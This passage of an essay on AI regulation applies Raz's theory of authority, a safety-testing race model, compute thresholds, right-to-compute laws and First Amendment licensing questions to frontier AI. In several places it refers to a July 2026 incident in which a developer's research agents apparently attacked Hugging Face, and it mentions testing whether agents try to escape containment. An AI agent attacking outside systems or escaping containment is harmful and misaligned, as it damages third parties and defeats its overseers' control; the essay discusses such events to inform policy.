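Expertise helps even less when the right decision depends on what a rival will do. Suppose two companies are about to release competing models in a market worth $1,200 million. They will split it equally if they release at the same time, but if one releases first, it will take $1,000 million and the other $200 million. A safety test is almost free, but it delays the release. Skipping it creates a 10% chance of an accident that causes $3,000 million of damage, which is an expected loss of $300 million.

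Assume that both companies know these figures and are conscientious, so each gives the damage its model does to strangers the same weight as its own losses. The table shows each company's expected result in millions of dollars.

| | Company B tests | Company B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A tests** | A: 600; B: 600 | A: 200; B: 700 |
| **Company A skips the test** | A: 700; B: 200 | A: 300; B: 300 |

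If B tests, A gets $700 million by skipping and $600 million by testing. If B skips, A gets $300 million by skipping and $200 million by testing. Either way, A gets $100 million more by skipping, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore skip and get $300 million each, although each would have got $600 million if both had tested. Neither has made a mistake about its model, and hiring more safety researchers would not help.

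A rule requiring both companies to run the test would double each one's result, provided that each could trust the other to follow it. A fine of more than $100 million would remove the advantage of skipping the test if officials caught every violation, but the fine would have to exceed $400 million if they caught only one in four. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference to these two companies unless they also cared about obeying the law or their reputations.

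The regulator can improve on the race even if it knows less than either company. If officials choose a mediocre test that removes only a third of the risk and costs each company $40 million, each gets $600 million minus $200 million in remaining expected damage and the $40 million for the test. That leaves $360 million, compared with $300 million in the race. In this example, a rule that both companies follow helps whenever it prevents more expected damage than it costs to comply with. If officials required a useless test at the same cost, each company would be left with $260 million, and under the normal justification thesis the officials would have no authority to require it.

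The argument also depends on whom the rule covers. If B skips the test and operates where the state cannot enforce its rules, a rule that binds only A reduces A's result from 300 to 200. A may still have a moral duty to protect the public, but the state could no longer claim that its rule helps A by restraining a rival. The companies could instead sign a private agreement, but each would have to let the other inspect its work, and competition authorities might reasonably suspect collusion. Two shops that fix prices face a similar table, except that their customers pay for the shops' gain. The safety rule is easier to defend because it also reduces the expected damage to strangers.

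Other problems need only an agreed answer. It matters little which side of the road people drive on as long as they all use the same one, and a government can choose the side without any special knowledge of driving. Companies similarly need a shared definition of a reportable incident and a shared deadline for reporting it, and they could not deduce which ones a legislature had chosen, however much they knew about machine learning.

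### Advice, orders and the right to give them

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, doubts that superior judgement, even where it exists, justifies obedience. He imagines a doctor who advises him to eat more fruit and vegetables. He can benefit from her knowledge by giving her advice great weight while remaining free to disagree. Himma allows two extreme exceptions, an adviser who never errs and a person who cannot judge at all. More generally, he accepts that deferring to an expert can make sense when second-guessing them would probably lead to harm.

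A developer that can tell when its regulator is wrong does better than one that always defers. Suppose the developer is right 90 times in 100, the imaginary regulator is right 95 times, and the developer would avoid four of the regulator's five mistakes. The developer would then make nine mistakes that the regulator avoids, so they would disagree 13 times. If the developer could recognise the four disagreements in which the regulator was wrong, and deferred in the rest, it would be right 99 times. A frontier developer with good researchers might recognise some of them. Himma's objection is therefore strong when a regulator claims authority only because it predicts a model's dangers better. It is weaker in the race, where both companies already know the facts and the trouble begins when each acts on its own judgement.

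The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects to the same step. A client may make more money by following a financial adviser's instructions, but the adviser has no right to punish her if she ignores them. Raz answered that a power to impose duties need not include a right to rule, so the client's lack of accountability to the adviser would not refute him. Raz could also say that people may choose not to pursue money at all. A developer is not free to endanger strangers, so the regulator's position is stronger than the adviser's.

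Darwall's example also counts against developers. If better judgement alone created authority, a company that understood AI risks better than the public could claim authority over the public. Few people would accept that OpenAI's safety researchers may give binding orders to a hospital or a legislature because they know more about language models. The pharmacologist's example gives developers at most a reason not to obey regulation, and does not entitle them to decide what risks other people must bear.

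Christiano, who defends democratic authority, gives a darker example. An opponent of the Nazis agrees to run one of their chemical weapons factories because he knows he will run it worse than anyone else they might appoint. He slows production by following their orders, so the normal justification thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nathan Adams would avoid this result by also requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to accept responsibility for its power over others. A government that used AI safety inspections to find dissidents among a company's staff would fail that requirement, however skilled its inspectors were.

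### A good rule from the wrong process

Hershovitz thinks that Raz leaves out how a government reaches its decisions. Citizens care whether officials made a law behind closed doors, even if it is a good law, whereas a patient doesn't care whether her doctor read the medical literature or called a specialist, as long as the treatment is right. Hershovitz says citizens care because they want some control over decisions that shape their lives, because it is hard to identify experts on moral and political questions, and because taking part as equals shows respect for everyone's judgement. He also argues that Raz's picture of rulers and subjects fits democracy badly, because citizens of a good democracy are partly binding themselves.

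A secret committee of brilliant engineers might write better AI rules than an elected legislature. On a simple reading of the normal justification thesis, developers would then have to obey the committee. Hershovitz argues that the committee would still lack something that its technical success could not replace. He admits that democracy has a difficulty too, because it is not obvious that people who lose a vote have bound themselves, or how far their duty extends.

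In *The Limits of Razian Authority*, Tucker (2012) partly defends Raz. He takes Himma to object that the theory sets no limits on what an authority may order, and replies that Raz did limit jurisdiction, though "reluctantly and equivocally". Tucker finds Hershovitz's case against the expert dictator more powerful, but thinks critics should aim it at those limits on jurisdiction rather than at the normal justification thesis. That seems right for AI, because evidence that a safety rule works supports the rule but does not show that whoever wrote it was entitled to do so.

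In *The Problem of Authority*, a later restatement of his theory, Raz considered a related criticism, that political authority requires a special bond between a government and the people it governs. He examined whether consent or community membership could supply that bond. Cyr makes membership central. People judge some institutions by how well they do a job, but follow others partly because they represent a community to which those people belong. A technical agency that sets testing standards belongs mostly in the first group, and a parliament fits better in the second. This may explain why an engineer who thinks an agency's test is pointless could still respect the same test once parliament had debated it and made it law.

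### Can the developer tell?

Raz accepted that an authority is not much use to people who cannot recognise it. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) quotes his statement that "to exist authorities must be knowable". For Raz, it is enough that an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter would reveal whether the authority is legitimate; he did not demand certainty. A frontier developer with hundreds of staff can investigate a regulator's record, so it could not avoid a duty just by refusing to look.

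In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) doubts that subjects can meet even this condition. She points out that someone may act as if an authority were legitimate without believing that it is. A developer might follow every order because this seems safer, while its lawyers remain undecided about the regulator's competence. Subjects may also have no common scale for comparing better decisions with the value of deciding for themselves. And "reason" may be too vague for them to establish that following the authority improves anything. An AI developer could face all of these difficulties in deciding how much openness to give up for a small, uncertain reduction in risk.

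Kirby finds a tension in Raz's writings about whether a subject must believe that an authority is legitimate. If belief is necessary, obeying is consistent with relying on one's own judgement, because that judgement led the subject to accept the authority. But a government can then lose its authority over people with mistaken beliefs, including mistaken beliefs about what is good. If belief is unnecessary, the government keeps its authority over them, but their obedience no longer depends on their judgement in the same way. A sincere developer who wrongly thinks its regulator is incompetent would escape a duty to obey if belief is necessary, but not otherwise.

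Placani's argument weakens claims of superior expertise more than it weakens the argument from the race. Companies usually cannot check a regulator's record of predicting catastrophes, because too few have happened. They can more easily find out whether rivals are taking the same tests and whether officials punish those who don't. A regulator could therefore make its authority easier to recognise by publishing its methods, mistakes and inspection results, except for details that would help an attacker.

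### What states can know

Governments have begun to build the expertise that Raz's test requires. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, employ technical staff to evaluate advanced models. Both have relied heavily on companies' cooperation for access before release. A public evaluator can learn some things that a single developer cannot, such as how one company's safeguards compare with a rival's. But if a company chooses which model to share and for how long, evaluators can report only on what they were able to examine.

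In the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and OpenAI had the agents' records, but for several days neither company connected the two. A public body that received prompt reports from victims and developers might have matched them earlier, without needing to understand the research model better than OpenAI did. The attack is weaker evidence of how well officials would have used the information than of where it was missing.

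Outside evaluators can also work inside a company, where they would see failed experiments and internal warnings that published reports leave out. A voluntary pledge to admit them would therefore be useful, but it would not guarantee that they could speak freely or stay after an argument with management. After the July attack, OpenAI could limit what the investigators from METR and Redwood examined and published. If a company could limit a permanent evaluator in the same way, the state would get a better account of the company's safety work, but one the company still partly controlled.

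California's regular risk summaries and the European Commission's power to evaluate models may give officials better information. But the companies supply the summaries, and a power to evaluate is of little use without staff who can do the evaluations. The existence of an office or a statute does not show that officials are competent.

A state may ask developers for information without being an expert itself. An incident report can improve safety across the industry even if the official who receives it only recognises that two companies have described the same fault. A state can therefore have authority to require reports before it has authority to judge a model, and the reports help officials learn what they would need to know to judge one. Authority to block a release depends much more on whether officials understand the particular model and its tests.

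### Four subjects

In cybersecurity, the state has a strong claim to authority where companies affect one another or outsiders. No developer sees every attack, and each has reason to hide its own failures, so officials can help by requiring reports and common containment standards. The state's claim weakens as its orders become more detailed. A company's engineers may know much better than a regulator which monitoring software suits their system, so the regulator could specify how quickly the company must detect an escape and leave the choice of software to the engineers.

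The state has a different advantage on biological weapons, because governments keep some information about weapons and possible attackers secret. Without that information, a company's biologists may misjudge how useful a model's answers would be. The developers whose tests could not rule out that their models would help novices had also reached the limits of their own knowledge. The state has a strong claim to require safeguards against serious assistance with weapons, especially if a careful company would otherwise lose customers to a careless one. It has a weaker claim to forbid ordinary biology questions, because officials know no more about most of them than medical researchers do.

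The independence condition counts heavily against state authority over political content. People should form their own opinions about elections, taxes and wars, even if an official panel would form better ones. Officials also have an obvious interest in how a chatbot describes them, so there is little reason to expect their orders to improve its answers. A narrow rule against giving voters the wrong polling date is easier to justify, since the government sets the date and voters lose no valuable independence by being told the correct one.

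Officials know least about a company's internal research. They would probably make worse decisions than its staff about network designs, training methods or which experiments to run, so Raz's test gives them little authority over those choices. They have a much stronger claim to authority over experiments that endanger outsiders. If a company gives hundreds of agents tools for breaking into software, a rule requiring a secure test environment and constant monitoring can bind the company even though its researchers know the agents far better than government inspectors do.

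## May a state control computing power?

Much of the appeal of regulating compute is that officials can count a company's chips even if they cannot judge its research. They can know that somebody is about to train a very large model without understanding the network's design.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry and colleagues base their case for regulating compute on four properties, one of which is that it is detectable. A large data centre can cover several football fields and needs cooling equipment, building permits and a lot of electricity. They cite an estimate that in 2023 only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the size class used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. However, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, and finding the building does not reveal which programs it runs, since most data centres do other work besides AI.

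Compute is also excludable. A chip can do only so much work at once, so one person's use of it prevents someone else's, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect an unwanted user. Nobody can cut off a user of a published algorithm this way. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and looking up how fast each one works. They have no similar way to measure a research team's talent, and Sastry and colleagues think that privacy and freedom of thought rightly limit any attempt to govern talent. The supply chain for compute is also concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips, and it depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA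 for AI, an NPT for AI* that AI chips have even fewer suppliers than nuclear material.

These properties make control feasible without justifying it. Printing presses were also large, few and easy to find, and censors licensed them for that reason. Control has to be justified by the danger and by the lack of a milder way to prevent it. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on deployment alone would fail against the gravest risks. Thieves who steal a model's weights can run a copy on relatively few chips, which inspectors are unlikely to find. And if someone uses a model to design a pathogen, the design can spread far beyond where the model ran.

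This is a functionalist argument, so it gives officials no reason to monitor the chips of the twelve-person hiring firm, whose software might run on a single server. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone and control computing power only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

### Reports and customer checks

A state's mildest option is to ask for information. Belfield proposes that companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to argue, with evidence, that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually get approval before starting. He also describes how auditors could look for secret runs by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not return a solution in time might be busy with unreported work. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in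 use, but not what it was computing.

A duty to give notice restricts a company's freedom to keep its plans private. That freedom has some value, because a rival could learn a lot from the date and size of a training run. Officials would therefore have to keep the notices confidential. Otherwise the burden is light for a company that already spends months planning the run. Christiano's argument from equal say would support the duty. Raz's test would also support it, because officials can use a notice before they are competent to judge a model.

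Approval is a far heavier demand than notice, and someone could accept Belfield's first step while rejecting his last. Opponents of compute regulation can fairly point out, however, that he presents notice as a step that may lead to required approval. When he wrote in September 2024, a US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

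A register of chip owners would miss developers who rent chips. A state could require cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, to check who their large customers are, much as banks do when someone opens an account. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

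A provider can spot a large training run without reading its customer's data, because it needs only the number of chips and the length of the rental, both of which are on the bill. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each of which completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they complete 4 × 10^18 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^25 in 104 days (about 9 million seconds). A customer who wanted to avoid attention could rent 2,500 chips from each of four providers, though the training would be slower. To detect this, the providers would have to share information about their customers, which would make the monitoring more intrusive.

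Customer checks take away the freedom to rent computers anonymously. This matters to a dissident who wants to analyse leaked documents, but she needs only a few chips for an afternoon, so checks limited to large customers would not affect her. Mill's register of poison buyers is a good model for those checks, since a cloud provider could keep similar records without refusing the sale. Mill's argument would not justify reading everything that customers compute, because his druggist records the sale but does not monitor the buyer afterwards.

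### Allocation and denial

A state can also decide who gets compute. Governments already subsidise it for some users, and Sastry and colleagues discuss using allocation to favour beneficial projects, spread AI development more widely or change its overall pace. A government that buys computing time for university researchers takes money from taxpayers but does not restrict developers. A government that ordered a cloud provider to give a hospital the chips a developer had already rented would interfere with property and contracts.

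In ordinary times, the harm principle cannot justify either the subsidy or the forced transfer, since a developer does not harm a hospital by renting chips first. An equal say can justify the subsidy, because citizens may decide together which research to pay for, but Nozick's minimal state could not pay for it. A functionalist could defend even the forced transfer during an epidemic if researchers urgently needed the chips to design a vaccine, but the state would have to return them afterwards. Withholding chips to slow all AI progress is harder to defend than either policy, because restraining unsafe work this way also burdens developers whose work is safe.

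Denying access to computing power is the most severe measure. Belfield suggests barring companies that refuse to follow the rules on frontier AI from accumulating the most advanced chips. Governments already use export controls to deny chips to some foreign buyers. Sastry and colleagues also list technical methods, such as limiting how many chips can be linked together, disabling chips remotely, or designing them so that a risky training run needs the consent of several parties.

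Belfield calls access to these chips a "privilege", which assumes part of what he needs to prove. On most liberal views, people may buy and use equipment unless the state has a good reason to stop them. The state would have such a reason if a company let its agents attack outsiders and then refused to improve its containment, but not if the company had merely grown large. Remote control is also dangerous, because an official who can switch off a reckless developer's chips may be able to switch off an opposition newspaper's. Requiring several independent bodies to consent would reduce that danger, but it would also slow the response to an emergency.

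Local governments restrict computing power for quite different reasons. According to CalMatters' *Newsom Clamps Down on California Data Centers* (2026), hundreds of American cities have banned data centres or reversed approvals after public protests. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. New York's legislature passed a moratorium on data-centre growth, and the ACLU's *Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills* urged the governor to approve it.

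California's legislature chose regulation over a ban. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven laws on data centres. CalMatters reports that three move the cost of electrical infrastructure from households to operators, three require companies to disclose their use of water and other resources, and one makes data centres ineligible for exemptions from environmental review.

The case for these laws is the familiar one about harm to neighbours, and it doesn't depend on what the buildings are used for. This lends some support to industry groups' complaint, reported in CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*, that legislators had singled out data centres among the many industries that use large amounts of electricity and water. If a city's real objection is to AI, banning data centres is a poor way to address it, since the company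 can train the same model in another city.

### How a compute threshold works

Any of these measures needs a rule about which developers it covers. Lawmakers have mostly used the total number of operations in training, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

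Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words on which the company trains it. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It performs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change to improve the prediction.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the threshold of 10^25 in the EU's AI Act, so European officials would presume that the model poses systemic risk, and its developer would have to evaluate it and reduce its risks unless it persuaded them otherwise. It is below the threshold of 10^26 in California's SB 53, so the developer would have no duties under that law unless it had trained another model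 above that threshold.

Legislators regulate by compute because a company can calculate it before training a model. Belfield explains that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but companies often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Regulating by compute also spares small companies, since only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, which they carry out perhaps once or twice a year.

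### What a threshold misses

Compute is only a proxy for danger. A company with poor methods might use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a mediocre model and come under SB 53, while a more skilful competitor uses 5 × 10^25 to train a better one and falls outside the law. A small model trained only on biological data could be dangerous with a tiny fraction of either amount. Training compute also excludes the operations a model performs when it answers questions, although many recent models give much better answers when given more time.

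The compute needed for a given capability also falls over time, as researchers find better algorithms and better data. A common estimate is that it falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a competitor could match the 400-billion-parameter model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two. Estimates vary widely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold, and some estimates are higher still. The table includes a tenfold rate to show how much the results depend on the rate assumed.

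| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until the model falls below the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 14 months |
| Fourfold | 9 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 11 months |
| Tenfold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 7 months |

The later model would be as capable as the first and as dangerous in the wrong hands, but only the first would be above the threshold. Meanwhile, companies are using more compute to train models. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Belfield cites a projection that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will be possible by 2030. That would be 2,000 times California's threshold of 10^26, and by then a model trained with 10^26 might be quite ordinary.

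These trends give legislators reasons both to lower and to raise a threshold. If it is meant to catch every model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, officials should lower it as methods improve. If it is meant to catch the few models whose abilities nobody yet understands, they should raise it as companies train larger ones. Belfield expects thresholds to rise, which suits the second purpose. But a rising threshold would exempt older kinds of model from scrutiny even if tests had shown them to be dangerous, so the state would need another rule for those, based on what they can do.

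*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2024) treats a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. This seems the right use for such a rough measure. Flagging a harmless model is a tolerable mistake if its developer only has to do some tests and paperwork. It would be much more serious if the threshold decided whether the company could train the model at all. Europe's rules partly correct the opposite error, missing a dangerous model, because the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if it is capable enough.

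Lawmakers do not have to apply the same filter to every kind of harm. A proposal by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) covers only the most sophisticated AI systems, not software for tasks such as processing insurance claims. It notes that many foreseeable abuses of AI are already illegal. For the same reason, ordinary discrimination law should govern a firm that uses AI in hiring, whatever the size of its model.

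### The right to compute

Some legislators think the state should have to justify any restriction on computing. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) records that Montana's governor signed the first law of this kind on 16 April 2025. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), government restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and almost anything else that helps process data.

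The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples: ensuring that critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk management policy, dealing with fraud and deception, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and stopping nuisances caused by data centres. The list is not exhaustive. An earlier draft by the Montana Legislature limited compelling interests to "public health or safety", but the final text does not. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* mistakenly quotes the draft as the law and says the law requires a shutdown mechanism, though legislators had removed that requirement.

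The idea of a right to compute grew partly out of opposition to compute thresholds. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* describes how Steve Cobb, who works for an AI company, wrote a model policy and suggested a constitutional amendment to a New Hampshire legislator. Cobb was worried by SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. ALEC, a group that drafts model laws for American legislators, now offers its own *Right to Compute Act*.

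No other US state had enacted a similar law by the time the main bills stalled in 2026. New Hampshire's House rejected the constitutional amendment in January but passed an ordinary bill in March. That bill, the New Hampshire General Court's *Right to Compute Act* (2026), follows Montana's test but adds privacy to the rights on which it is based. The Senate sent it for further study in May. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* passed a House committee in June. It would require restrictions to be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling governmental interest", but only when state agencies or local governments impose them. Legislators in South Carolina have also introduced a bill.

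Supporters of the new right-to-compute laws want the burden of proof to fall on the state. American courts normally uphold an economic regulation if they can think of any reasonable basis for it, and *The Right to Compute*, an essay supporting the laws, objects that legislators therefore have to show almost nothing. Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to compute explained*, compare computers with printing presses and argue that Americans have generally been free to own tools and experiment with them without permission. They want the state to punish fraud or sabotage rather than restrict computing capacity.

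The argument from property is strong for ordinary machines. A family should not need a licence to own a powerful home server. But owning a thing has never included a right to endanger strangers with it, and the owner of 10,000 chips can create dangers that the owner of a laptop cannot. A libertarian who follows Nozick would let the state restrict a sufficiently risky use of property, so the remaining question is how risky a large training run is.

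Privacy is a strong objection to inspecting what people compute, but it hardly applies to counting the chips in a warehouse. The argument from free expression is more difficult. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* considers a hypothetical government ban on models above a certain size. A government can suppress speech by controlling what speakers need, even if the thing it controls is not speech. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that large newspapers used. Defenders of the ban would therefore need more than the argument that it was aimed at computation and that much computation expresses nothing. A limit on training compute would be most suspect if officials applied it mainly to companies whose chatbots criticised them.

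### Would the right protect a very large training run?

Montana's Act would rule out less than its wording suggests. It applies to the state government and to Montana's cities and counties, but it does not displace federal law. Because it is an ordinary statute, a later legislature can repeal it or make exceptions. The phrase "lawful purposes" also leaves legislators some room, since they decide what is lawful. The right is therefore strongest against agencies and local councils. A Montana city that banned data centres outright would have to show that controls on noise or water use could not solve the problem.

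If a US state applied Montana's test in good faith to its own rules on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a duty to report an accident would probably survive. It might not even count as a restriction, because the developer could keep using its chips. New York's requirement to file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model is a condition on using chips, so the government would have to defend it. It could do so fairly easily, because preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest and a short form is about the least restrictive means available.

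A duty to test models for help with weapons would be harder to defend but could still pass, particularly if developers could stop testing once their models had been shown to be safe. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would probably fail, because compute is an imperfect proxy for danger and a narrowly tailored rule should not block a harmless large model while allowing a dangerous small one. A government could also hardly meet the "demonstrably" standard by saying that it could not rule out a catastrophe.

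The moral arguments support something close to this without any statute. Barkley and Chinault would object even to a high threshold. They accept that SB 1047 was aimed only at the largest developers, but believe it would have made it easier for legislators to regulate at any level later. Some arithmetic supports this slippery-slope argument, although such arguments are often weak because a legislature can stop where it likes.

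If the compute needed for a capability kept falling threefold a year for ten years, it would fall by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. The model that takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today would then take about 6 × 10^20. A good home graphics card that completed 10^14 useful operations a second could do that in about 70 days, if it had enough memory. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. If it did, a state that regulated compute to keep the same capability under control would eventually have to supervise home computers, and could no longer argue that its rules burden only a few very rich companies. Control of compute is easier to justify as a way to give a government time to prepare defences that do not depend on who owns a computer, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

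## May a state license or forbid AI models?

A state can regulate AI more precisely by targeting models than by limiting chips. It could ask a developer to publish a few facts or forbid a training run, but a good argument for asking for disclosure does little to justify a ban.

### From disclosure to approval

The table ranks the powers a state can claim over a model, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

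| Power | What the developer loses | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some secrecy and staff time | Officials, customers or the public can use the information |
| Audit | Control over who sees its records and systems | The company's own account is not reliable enough, and the auditors are competent and discreet |
| Liability | Money, after an accident | The model caused a wrongful harm and the developer ought to pay for it |
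| Conditions of use | Some customers and features | The use is dangerous and the condition would make it less so |
| Approval before release | The freedom to release a model until an official agrees | Later remedies would come too late, and officials can tell dangerous models from safe ones |
| Approval before training | The freedom to build the model at all | Training would itself endanger outsiders, or nobody could control the finished model |

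The order is not strict, since the threat of unlimited liability may deter a company more than a licence that takes a week to get. But liability works worst for the largest accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $10 billion caused $100 billion of damage, its victims would bear $90 billion of the loss, and its managers would have had too little financial reason to prevent it. A state could require developers to buy insurance, although insurers, like officials, have few past catastrophes to learn from.

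Under approval regulation, a company may not train or release a model until a public body permits it, so the model is blocked if officials do nothing. A regulator with a lighter power, such as withdrawing dangerous models, has to act and give its reasons, and people can use the model until then. Approval keeps a dangerous model off the market while officials examine it, but it also lets a slow or timid agency block a useful one without finding anything wrong with it.

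*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes an approval scheme for the United States that borrows from aircraft certification and the staged approval of medicines. Officials could control training, the release of a model's weights, and access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's computers.

Approval before training is the hardest of these to justify, because an official cannot test a model that does not exist yet. She can check the company's security, its plan for containing agents and its results with earlier models, so she could reasonably refuse permission until the company fixed a weakness in its security or containment. If she refused because of what the model might learn to do, she would mostly be guessing.

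### Is computer code speech?

In the United States, the main constitutional objection to licensing AI models comes from the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech". If releasing a model is a form of speech, an agency that licenses models resembles a censor. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so lawyers argue from lower-court cases about encryption and DVDs.

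In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California, wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with its source code, the instructions as programmers write and read them. The State Department treated the program as a weapon that needed an export licence. A district court agreed with Bernstein in 1996 that his code was speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. It objected that officials could refuse a licence without clear criteria, a firm deadline or review by a court. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent.

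Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider what a program can do when they assess the government's reasons for restricting it.

A developer could persuade a court that its code is speech and still lose the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), Eric Corley, a magazine publisher, had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order to take the program down, because the order targeted the program's function and not any idea it expressed. Mark and Scher list later cases in which courts upheld restrictions on software for simulating nuclear reactors and for making untraceable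 guns.

### Algorithms, weights and outputs

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, because engineers write them as text and discuss them with one another. They expect weaker protection for a company's commercial algorithms than for academic work such as Bernstein's.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers instruct a machine rather than a person. Weights are similar in this way to object code, the form of a program that a computer executes and people can barely read. Mark and Scher say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*. The panel expressed no opinion on object code, because the program at issue, Snuffle, was in source code, so the case supports their argument less than they suggest.

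There are other reasons to doubt their view of weights. Nobody discusses a digital photograph pixel by pixel, yet publishing one is clearly speech. Scientists also publish weights so that colleagues can study them, which is close to what Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle. And in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions as speech. But a photograph means something to anyone who looks at it, while weights mean very little until a computer runs them. A court might reasonably protect a researcher who publishes a small model for study while letting officials regulate what a large model can do.

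A model's outputs look more like speech, since they are often ordinary sentences. Mark and Scher consider three traditional reasons for protecting speech: voters need information, individuals need to express themselves, and people find the truth by hearing many views. They conclude that the First Amendment protects a model's output as the amplified speech of the person using it. A painter controls her brush more closely than a user controls a chatbot, but they doubt a court would deny protection for that reason. They do not think the model has speech rights of its own, as corporations do, because a model is not made up of people.

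Peter Salib, a law professor, rejects even this limited protection in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a model's output is not speech by anyone with First Amendment rights, since the developer does not know what the model will produce and the user does not write it. Eugene Volokh, another First Amendment scholar, relies on the reader's rights instead. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, although the foreign authors may have had no First Amendment rights. Mark and Scher reply that output does not become speech just because it has an audience, any more than a falling tree speaks when somebody hears it.

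In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech, in a case against Character Technologies. A 14-year-old boy had talked to the company's chatbot for months before he killed himself. The judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

Volokh's argument is strong for a chatbot that answers questions about history, because a government that controlled the answers would control what people could learn. It is much weaker for an agent that sends commands to another company's server. The commands in the July attack on Hugging Face were text, but they weren't meant to inform anyone. A state can regulate such an agent without deciding whether an essay by the same model is speech.

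### Why a licence resembles censorship

A prior restraint is a government order or licence rule that stops speech before it is published. American courts distrust it more than punishment after publication. A jury can read the published words and see what harm followed, but a censor can only predict the harm, and the public may never learn what the censor stopped. Censors also risk more blame for what they allow than for what they stop, as safety regulators do.

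In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema manager had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland admitted that the board would have approved the film, but it convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and set out three safeguards:

- The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be short and must only preserve the existing situation.
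- The procedure must ensure a prompt final decision by a judge.

Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot favour speakers they like. Mark and Scher derive four requirements for an approval agency from these rulings: the standards must be clear, decisions must be quick, applicants must have access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. They note that courts do not demand the same safeguards for a content-neutral permit, such as one to use a public park, although officials still need standards that a court can check.

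Content-neutral rules also have to meet an easier legal standard. The government must show that they are substantially related to an important interest, whereas rules based on the content of speech must be narrowly tailored to a compelling one. Mark and Scher expect an approval scheme to involve both kinds. Testing whether an agent tries to escape concerns its behaviour, but testing whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon requires examining the content of its answers.

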